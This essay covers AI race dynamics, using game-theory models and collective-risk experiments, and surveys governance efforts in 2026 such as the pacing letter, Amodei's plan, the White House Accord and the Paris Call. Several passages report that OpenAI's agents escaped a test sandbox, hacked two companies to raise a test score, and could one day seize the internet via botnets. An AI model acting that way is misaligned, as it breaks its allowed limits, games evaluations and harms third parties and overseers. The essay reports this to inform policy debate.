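At a danger of 3%, both firms would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. Faster safety research helps because firms then give up less by pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower cutoff falls from 2% to 0.8% and the upper one from 5% to 2%, so a danger of 3% then rules out perpetual racing.

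The firms in this model would still race at a danger of just under 2% a year, which is alarming for everyone else because it adds up to about an 18% chance of disaster per decade. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about the harm to society would pace more readily. Firms that cooperate may not choose the safest course either. With the figures in the 3% row, in one equilibrium the firms take turns developing beyond the line, and both earn more than they would by pacing.

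### What a short timeline does to the two firms

Suppose both firms come to expect a 20% chance each year of a transition that ends all profits, however fast they go. This works like extra impatience and raises r from 0.05 to about 0.27. If the danger above the line is constant, the cutoffs don't change, because r affects the value of racing and pacing equally.

But the firms become much less willing to wait. Suppose neither firm is ahead and both have already overshot the line, with a danger of 3% a year. If they expect no transition, both will stop for up to 6.4 years to let safety research catch up. If they expect one, they will stop for only about ten months, and will race if the research needs longer.

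A short timeline matters even more when the danger grows as firms get further ahead of safety. Suppose the yearly chance of disaster starts at zero and rises by half a percentage point with each year of racing. Fudenberg and Koh convert this path into an "effective hazard", the constant danger that would make racing worth the same. The effective hazard is about 5.3% if firms don't expect the transition, which is high enough to rule out racing, but only 1.9% if they do, which is too low to sustain pacing. The physical danger is the same in both cases, but firms that expect profits to end soon give little weight to the later years, when a disaster is most likely.

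The same belief might also make the firms think AI is more dangerous, which favours pacing. In this example, pacing would become possible again if they thought the danger rose by 0.55 points a year. To rule out racing, they would have to think it rose by about 1.6 points a year, more than three times the original figure. But people who expect a singularity may also expect progress to be far more profitable. If a − b rose from 0.04 to 0.20, pacing would require a constant danger of at least 10% a year.

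These calculations assume that the firms' speed doesn't affect when the transition arrives. That is a strong assumption, because these firms are building the technology. If racing brings forward a transition that wipes out profits, the firms have another reason to slow down.

### Progress that a rival cannot see

AI companies usually have stronger systems internally than they have released. In a version of the model that accounts for this, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly speeds up then builds a lead before its rival can respond, and keeps it.

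With the figures from the table and a constant danger of 3%, pacing can survive a delay of almost twelve years. At 2.1%, where pacing is barely worthwhile, the limit is about 13 months. A 20% yearly chance of a transition shortens the limit at 3% to about 19 months. Above 5%, pacing can survive any delay, because racing is too dangerous even for a firm that nobody is watching. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay, and they mention METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

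### A race with one winner

Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line, so it leaves out the motive to win a permanent prize by arriving first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits a firm's incentive to race into its impatience, the danger it imposes on others, and its contest with rivals. Shared danger can weaken that contest only if the firms fear a disaster more than losing.

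In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model a race that ends when one team builds the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

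A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to each of the others, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team would therefore accept any probability of disaster below e in order to win rather than let a rival succeed safely. With an enmity of 0.1, it would accept a risk of almost 10%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought falling behind a rival was unacceptable. Someone who expects the winner to rule permanently might have an enmity close to 1.

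If all the teams know each other's skill, the leader cuts its safety until the second team no longer wants to compete by cutting its own. At that point, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity lowers that chance to 40%.

The next table shows the average chance of disaster when skill ranges from 0 to 2, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

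| | No team knows any team's skill | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous here because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. But it sometimes lowers the risk. If skill ranges only from 0 to 0.5 and enmity is 0.5, two teams that know everything face a 67% risk, compared with 78% if each knows only its own skill.

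This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh's finding that transparency helps, but the teams in the older model choose their level of safety only once, so they can't use what they learn to punish a rival for racing. Two laboratories that publish their progress without an agreement may therefore speed up out of fear of each other. If they had an agreement, the same information could support it by exposing a breach in time to respond.

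Armstrong and colleagues also show that the threat of a shared disaster isn't enough to make a race safe. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, their model assumes that a disaster would hit all the teams equally, and the teams still cut safety.

### How far away the finish is

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which the expected time to the goal determines which behaviour spreads. Developers earn something at each step, and the winner collects a large prize at the end. Those who ignore safety move faster, 1.5 times as fast in the main example, but risk a setback that wipes out everything they have gained. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy does best.

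In one set of examples, the prize for reaching the goal is 10,000 and the market yields 4 in ordinary revenue a step. If the goal is 100 steps away, the prize is worth 100 a step, which makes ordinary revenue almost irrelevant. If it is a million steps away, the prize is worth only 0.01 a step, so developers care mainly about ordinary revenue and whether anyone will catch them cutting corners. Unsafe development takes over in the short race unless a setback is very likely, while safe strategies usually prevail in the long race.

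If we ignore everything except the prize in the short race, two safe developers can each expect half of it. Two unsafe developers also split the prize and reach it 1.5 times as fast, but each keeps its share only if it avoids a setback. Both are better off safe when the chance of a setback is above a third. But an unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize, so against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, safety is the better choice only when the chance of a setback is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe behaviour spreads even though everyone would be better off if all developers were safe.

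More competitors widen this range, since one unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones. In the short race, the result is the same even if the setback hits every competitor, probably because a developer about to lose the prize has little left to lose.

If that is right, people who think the finish is near will need rules against cutting corners more than people who think it is far away do. Han and colleagues also find that such rules sometimes do harm. When the risk is low enough, everyone gains from going faster, and in some long races developers are too cautious. In the model, the distance to the goal is fixed, although an accident or a loss of public trust could lengthen it.

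Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran a similar race with people recruited online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Paired players chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The faster player won a large prize but risked losing everything. The risk depended on how often they had chosen unsafe development, and its maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

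People made fewer unsafe choices when the maximum risk was 60% than when it was 10%, but raising it to 90% made no further difference. They reacted much more to their rival. If the rival had just made an unsafe choice, the odds that a player would do the same were about 2.3 times as high. Players who were behind also seemed to take more risks, although this was significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.11). Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned to test either pattern, and the two predictions they registered in advance both failed. Players' unsafe choices also endangered only themselves, so the experiment can't show how people behave when their recklessness could ruin someone else.

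### Paying to avoid a shared loss

Experimenters have studied shared danger mostly with climate change in mind. In the collective-risk game from *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008), each member of a six-person group received €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common pot in each of ten rounds. If the pot reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left. If not, they all lost it with a probability they had known from the start.

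If all six pay half their money, each goes home with €20. The table compares this with what each could expect if nobody paid.

| Chance of losing everything if the group falls short | Expected money if nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Even at 90%, when paying was clearly better for the group, half the groups failed, most of them narrowly. At 10%, the players were right not to pay if they only wanted to maximise their expected earnings.

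A 10% risk from AI could still be large enough for rivals to act on. The players in this experiment had to give up half their money to prevent the loss. A company that could prevent a total loss by giving up 5% of its value should be willing to do so at any risk above 5%, provided its rivals do their part. People may also fear extinction far more than losing €36. But the experiment suggests that people who think the danger is small compared with what they would give up in a pause won't accept one just because the danger is shared.

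### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Milinski's players knew that €120 would prevent the disaster. Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before it becomes dangerous, or how much safety work would be enough. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested how this kind of uncertainty affects cooperation. Groups nearly always avoided disaster when they knew the threshold, even if they were unsure how much damage crossing it would do, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't know where the threshold was.

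Suppose ten players must together provide 150 units of restraint to prevent a disaster. Each player loses 1 point for every unit they provide and 15 points if the disaster happens. If the others have provided 149 units, even a selfish player would provide the last one, giving up 1 point to save 15. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200. One more unit then lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth 0.15 points to the player who provides it and 1.5 points to the whole group. Everyone would gain if everyone contributed, but each player does better by leaving it to others, so the uncertainty turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

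Better science helps only if it narrows the range enough. In this example, a player gains by providing an extra unit only if the range is less than 15 units wide. Narrowing it from 30 units to 10 could therefore save the agreement, but narrowing it from 100 to 30 would not. Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* reports a test of such a dividing line, in which players' behaviour changed sharply around it.

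This suggests that a vague fear of superintelligence may not make rivals cooperate. Tests that show only roughly when AI systems become dangerous may not be enough either, if rivals can still believe that one more model would be safe. But *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people cooperate more when they know a threshold exists, even if they don't know exactly where, than when there is none.

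### When nobody knows the date

Uncertainty about timing did much less harm. In *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization* (2020), Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues repeated the game with 246 people, a 90% risk and no mention of climate change. Some groups played exactly ten rounds. For others, the game had a one-in-three chance of ending after each round from the eighth on. For the rest, it had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round from the sixth on. All players knew the average was ten rounds.

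| Timing of the last round | Groups that reached the target | Members of successful groups who gave exactly half |
|---|---|---|
| Always round 10 | 8 of 12 | 44% |
| Round 8 or later | 9 of 14 | 31% |
| Round 6 or later | 7 of 15 | 19% |

The differences in success could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.50). Bad luck with the dice may also have hurt the groups with the most uncertainty. Eight of their 15 games ended before round eight, compared with an expected number between five and six.

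Players who didn't know the date paid earlier. In successful groups, they also tended to match what the others had just given, unlike players with a fixed deadline. But more of them paid above or below their share. An unknown date may encourage rivals to act early, but also leave some of them resenting how little the others have done.

This result is more encouraging for AI timelines than the one on thresholds. If governments knew what they had to do to avoid disaster, they might manage it without knowing whether the deadline was 2028 or 2035. But Fernández Domingos and colleagues told all their players the odds and gave them at least six rounds. A government that expects the transition in 2045 has no reason to start as early as one that expects it in 2028, and may think the other's urgency is a negotiating tactic.

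### When rivals disagree about the danger

Disagreement about the size of the danger can be just as damaging. Suppose one of Fudenberg and Koh's firms thinks the danger above the safety line is 3% a year and the other thinks it is 1%. With the figures used earlier, the less worried firm prefers to race whatever its rival does. The more worried firm would like both to pace, but if it is ahead of a rival that will race regardless, it will slow down only if it thinks the danger is above 5%. So the less worried firm's estimate leads both to race.

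Partly because of this kind of disagreement, act65 expects the fear of destroying yourself with your own creation to deter less than the threat of nuclear retaliation did. The blog post suggests showing all sides that powerful models fail in ways their makers didn't intend. If a demonstration raised the less worried firm's estimate from 1% to 3%, both firms would prefer to pace, but each would still need a reason to believe the other would.

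## Can shared institutions be built in the time people expect to have?

In 2026 several people who thought AI might soon develop beyond human control tried to set up ways to slow it down. In June Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warned in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics would struggle to keep up. He compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. The same month, Anthropic called for a worldwide agreement to pause, or at least slow, the development of new frontier models (the most capable ones), according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). Six months later, companies and governments have signed several documents, but none limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

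### From a staff statement to Amodei's plan

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

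A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported the early total, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) soon counted 1,324 signatures. The signers wanted the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They asked for these tools in case a slowdown became necessary, but neither they nor their employers promised to slow down.

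*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026), gives a count from that evening based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of those at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. Nearly half the signatures came from people whose employer had already called for a slowdown. SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's xAI, was notably absent.

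On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the growth of their models' abilities to let safety work catch up. He wrote that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer because AI was helping to build its own successors. He thought that more capable agents behaving like those that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months such agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of later ones.

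Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, so that they could check both how it trains its models and the finished products. Some banks already have government supervisors working alongside their staff. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

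Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reported in November that they had begun work. Fudenberg and Koh had suggested such evaluators as a way to expose secret racing sooner. But if only one company admits evaluators, it reassures its rivals and learns nothing about them, so Altman's reply mattered most. He agreed that the industry should pace itself and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk wrote only "Dario is right", which committed him to no particular policy, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes.

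Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support. The two governments that would have to agree on the last step were hostile. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep the country out of global governance.

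### What companies and governments have signed

Two weeks after Amodei's essay, Trump received President Xi Jinping in Washington. The two governments agreed to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, according to statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said the United States was ahead by a year or more and saw no reason to open up to a country that was behind.

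On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and to make sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor check these controls, and a board committee oversees the results. The Accord provides for no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own auditor.

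Nobody can enforce the Accord directly. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, which adds that the signers left open the possibility of turning its terms into law later. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the Cato Institute, discusses how the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might in the meantime act against a company that breaks a public promise. That would work better for a promise to hire an auditor by a certain date, which a company either keeps or breaks, than for a promise to aim for a meeting, which a company could miss without deceiving anyone.

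The original document had no dates. At a meeting on 3 December, the six companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every deadline and still have no completed audit in the spring.

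In Europe, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty participants on 9 November, including the US Treasury Secretary. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the meeting ended with six countries and ten companies signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

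ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) describes an agreement in which AI developers promise to publish what they know about their models' abilities and risks, let qualified independent experts test them, and build ways to shut them down. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm. All signers are to share early warnings of serious incidents, and non-sensitive test results should go into a public database. The signers plan to build on an existing international network for evaluating advanced AI, which should save time. But they accept outside testing only "where appropriate", and they set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the agreement is too weak.

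Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). So far, his call has produced no text for governments to sign.

| Measure | Announced | Due | What holds the parties to it |
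|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic | 12 September | At work by November | The company's own promise |
| US–China incident channel | 25–26 September | No public date | Statements by both governments |
| White House Accord | 29 September | 31 December and 31 January | Public promises, possibly consumer law |
| Paris Call | 9 November | No date | Public promises |
| UN framework | 23 November | November 2027 | Nothing yet |

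The lists of signers overlap only partly. Google and Meta signed the Accord but not the Paris Call. Microsoft signed the Paris Call but not the Accord, although its chief executive attended the White House meeting. A company can therefore avoid a particular obligation by choosing which one to sign.

### Who gains from a slower pace

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't want the industry to police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow. It is preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a $30 trillion market. David Sacks, a technology investor who advised Trump on AI, had gone further in October 2025, accusing the company of spreading fear to get regulations that suit it.

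A general slowdown would help whoever is ahead, because rivals would have to agree not to catch up too fast and newcomers might face costs that established companies can easily afford. Critics can also point to Anthropic's other positions. Willison notes that it did not sign a July open letter defending open-weight models. Amodei instead called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the practice of training a model on a rival's output. He defends the crackdown on safety grounds, but it would also protect Anthropic's sales.

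The objection is much stronger against some parts of Amodei's plan than others. Admitting evaluators exposes Anthropic to criticism and gives it no obvious advantage over a rival that refuses them. But if the leading companies met in private to decide how fast AI should progress, they could easily protect their own position. Karpf's argument is a good reason to have legislators set any speed limit, and by November Amodei was asking for roughly that. His second essay proposes a federal law with risk assessments, testing and auditing, compulsory evaluators, a general power to pace development, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself.

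American antitrust law is also an obstacle to a private deal. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay products could well violate it. Good intentions may not make such a promise legal, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe construction, on the grounds that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Amodei concedes that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

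The government can give that support quickly when it wants to. In August 2020, a few months into the pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency put into effect an agreement that let competing makers of medical supplies coordinate with some protection against antitrust claims. An equivalent for AI would require a president who wanted the laboratories to slow down, and Trump has said he doesn't want that.

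### Cooperation, or only calls for it

No document from 2026 requires a company to delay a model. In the one clear case of restraint, OpenAI paused training after the July break-in, but it did so in response to its own accident and without any agreement with others. Meanwhile, Anthropic and xAI have been raising money to build more capable systems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of the White House Accord as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing yourself.

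States have behaved in much the same way. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres. At the summit, the two leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said the agreement had nothing to do with the two countries' competition for supremacy. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions it. So the two governments acted fastest where they wanted to hold each other back, and cooperated where neither had to give up an advantage.

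But some of this is more than talk. Anthropic now lets evaluators work inside the company, though nobody forced it to. Altman promised to follow within days, although his company competes with Anthropic more directly than any other. The American and Chinese governments had little to gain from an incident channel unless they thought they might need one. These are small steps, but the prize argument implies that these parties would refuse to take them.

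It is harder to say whether belief in a short timeline caused them. Amodei gives faster progress as one of his reasons, and Anthropic had called for a slowdown before the July incident. For most others, the incidents seem to have mattered more. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the events that preceded the Accord. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), the sponsors of three state AI laws called the same behaviour "a warning shot". A legislator can take that warning seriously while thinking a singularity is decades away or will never happen.

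The belief also gives the same people reasons both to slow down and to keep building. Amodei wants to slow down because he expects very powerful AI soon. For the same reason, he insists that authoritarian states must not build it first, supports restrictions on chips for China, and considers a complete stop both infeasible and undesirable. He thinks a leading company can draw others into a "race to the top" on safety, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) that rivals then follow Anthropic on speed as well as safety, which is a bad bargain if even the best safety practices are far from adequate. Whether he is right depends on how much rivals improve their safety for each month they speed up, which nobody has measured.

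### How long earlier agreements took

Diplomacy has historically been slow. The table shows how long four Cold War and environmental agreements took to start working. The last column applies those times to the believer from earlier examples, who thinks the transition has an even chance of happening within three years.

| Agreement | Starting point | In operation | Time taken | Chance of no transition by then |
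|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet hotline | End of the Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | August 1963 | 10 months | 82% |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Formal talks in Geneva, October 1958 | October 1963 | 5 years | 31% |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | UN resolution, December 1961 | March 1970 | 8 years | 15% |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Scientists' warning, June 1974 | January 1989 | 14½ years | 4% |

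These figures depend heavily on when you start counting. Governments began formal talks on the Montreal Protocol in December 1986, and it took effect 25 months later, which would give the believer a 62% chance. The final talks on the test ban lasted ten days. In both cases negotiators could move fast at the end because others had spent years on the science, the drafts and the arguments. AI agreements can also build on earlier work, since researchers have been testing models for years and the first prominent call for a pause dates from 2023.

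The hotline was set up quickly because only two governments had to agree, and neither had to give up weapons or inspect the other. Officials had already discussed the idea, but both sides hurried to build it only after a nuclear crisis in which messages took hours to arrive. The July break-in may have had a similar effect on a smaller scale.

The American and Chinese governments are now trying to build something close to a hotline for AI. By 17 November neither had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Seven weeks without these details is not yet a bad sign. If the two governments take ten months, as the Americans and Soviets did in 1962 and 1963, the channel will open in late July 2027, within the period when Amodei thinks agents could become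 able to seize the internet.

Setting up inspections takes much longer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could rely on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had existed since 1957, but the treaty's original members still had about two years after it took effect to bring their inspection agreements into force. China and France did not join the treaty until 1992. An agreement to limit AI would also need inspectors, and nobody has yet shown how they could confirm that a rival state is not training a powerful system in secret.

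Countries might reach an agreement sooner if they leave the strictest limits for later, as they did with the Montreal Protocol. Its first version only required rich countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the late 1990s. But it let members tighten the limits later without each having to ratify a new treaty, and in 1990 they agreed to phase those chemicals out altogether. Guterres's framework could also leave its limits for later. The comparison is imperfect, because chemical companies could sell substitutes for what they gave up and an AI company that slows down has nothing equivalent to sell.

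### What could be ready within a year or two

Evaluators, auditors and incident channels can start within a year, because a few people can decide to set them up and most of the necessary organisations already exist. It is less certain how much good they will do. An incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong and somebody has noticed. Auditors who check a company against standards it helped write will catch carelessness more reliably than flaws in the standards.

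Binding law within two years is possible but uncertain. California took just under two years to bring an AI safety law into force. A senator introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, the governor vetoed it that September, and a narrower law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A federal limit on the speed of AI development would be harder to pass. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), but Trump has two years left in office and has promised not to slow development. If he vetoed a bill, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him.

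A verified limit on AI development that covers both the United States and China looks out of reach on that schedule. The two governments would have to agree on what to limit while each suspects the other of wanting to cripple it, and then invent a way to verify compliance. Their leaders met three times in 2026, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the third meeting brought a pledge of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Someone who expects the transition in three years shouldn't count on such a treaty, but there is good reason to start work on one now for anyone who expects it in fifteen.

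Because inspection is so slow, negotiators will be tempted to limit only what everyone can already see. The 1963 test ban succeeded partly because it left out underground tests, which the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree how to monitor. The ban kept most radioactive fallout out of the air, but both countries went on testing underground for more than a quarter of a century. AI companies would find it easiest to agree to hold back public releases, since nobody can release a model to the public in secret. After endorsing Amodei's essay, Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

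That would protect people from misuse of the newest models. It would do little about the danger that worries Amodei most, which can arise before a model is released. A company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test. Of the measures in place so far, only giving evaluators access like that of employees could let them routinely see what such models do before release.
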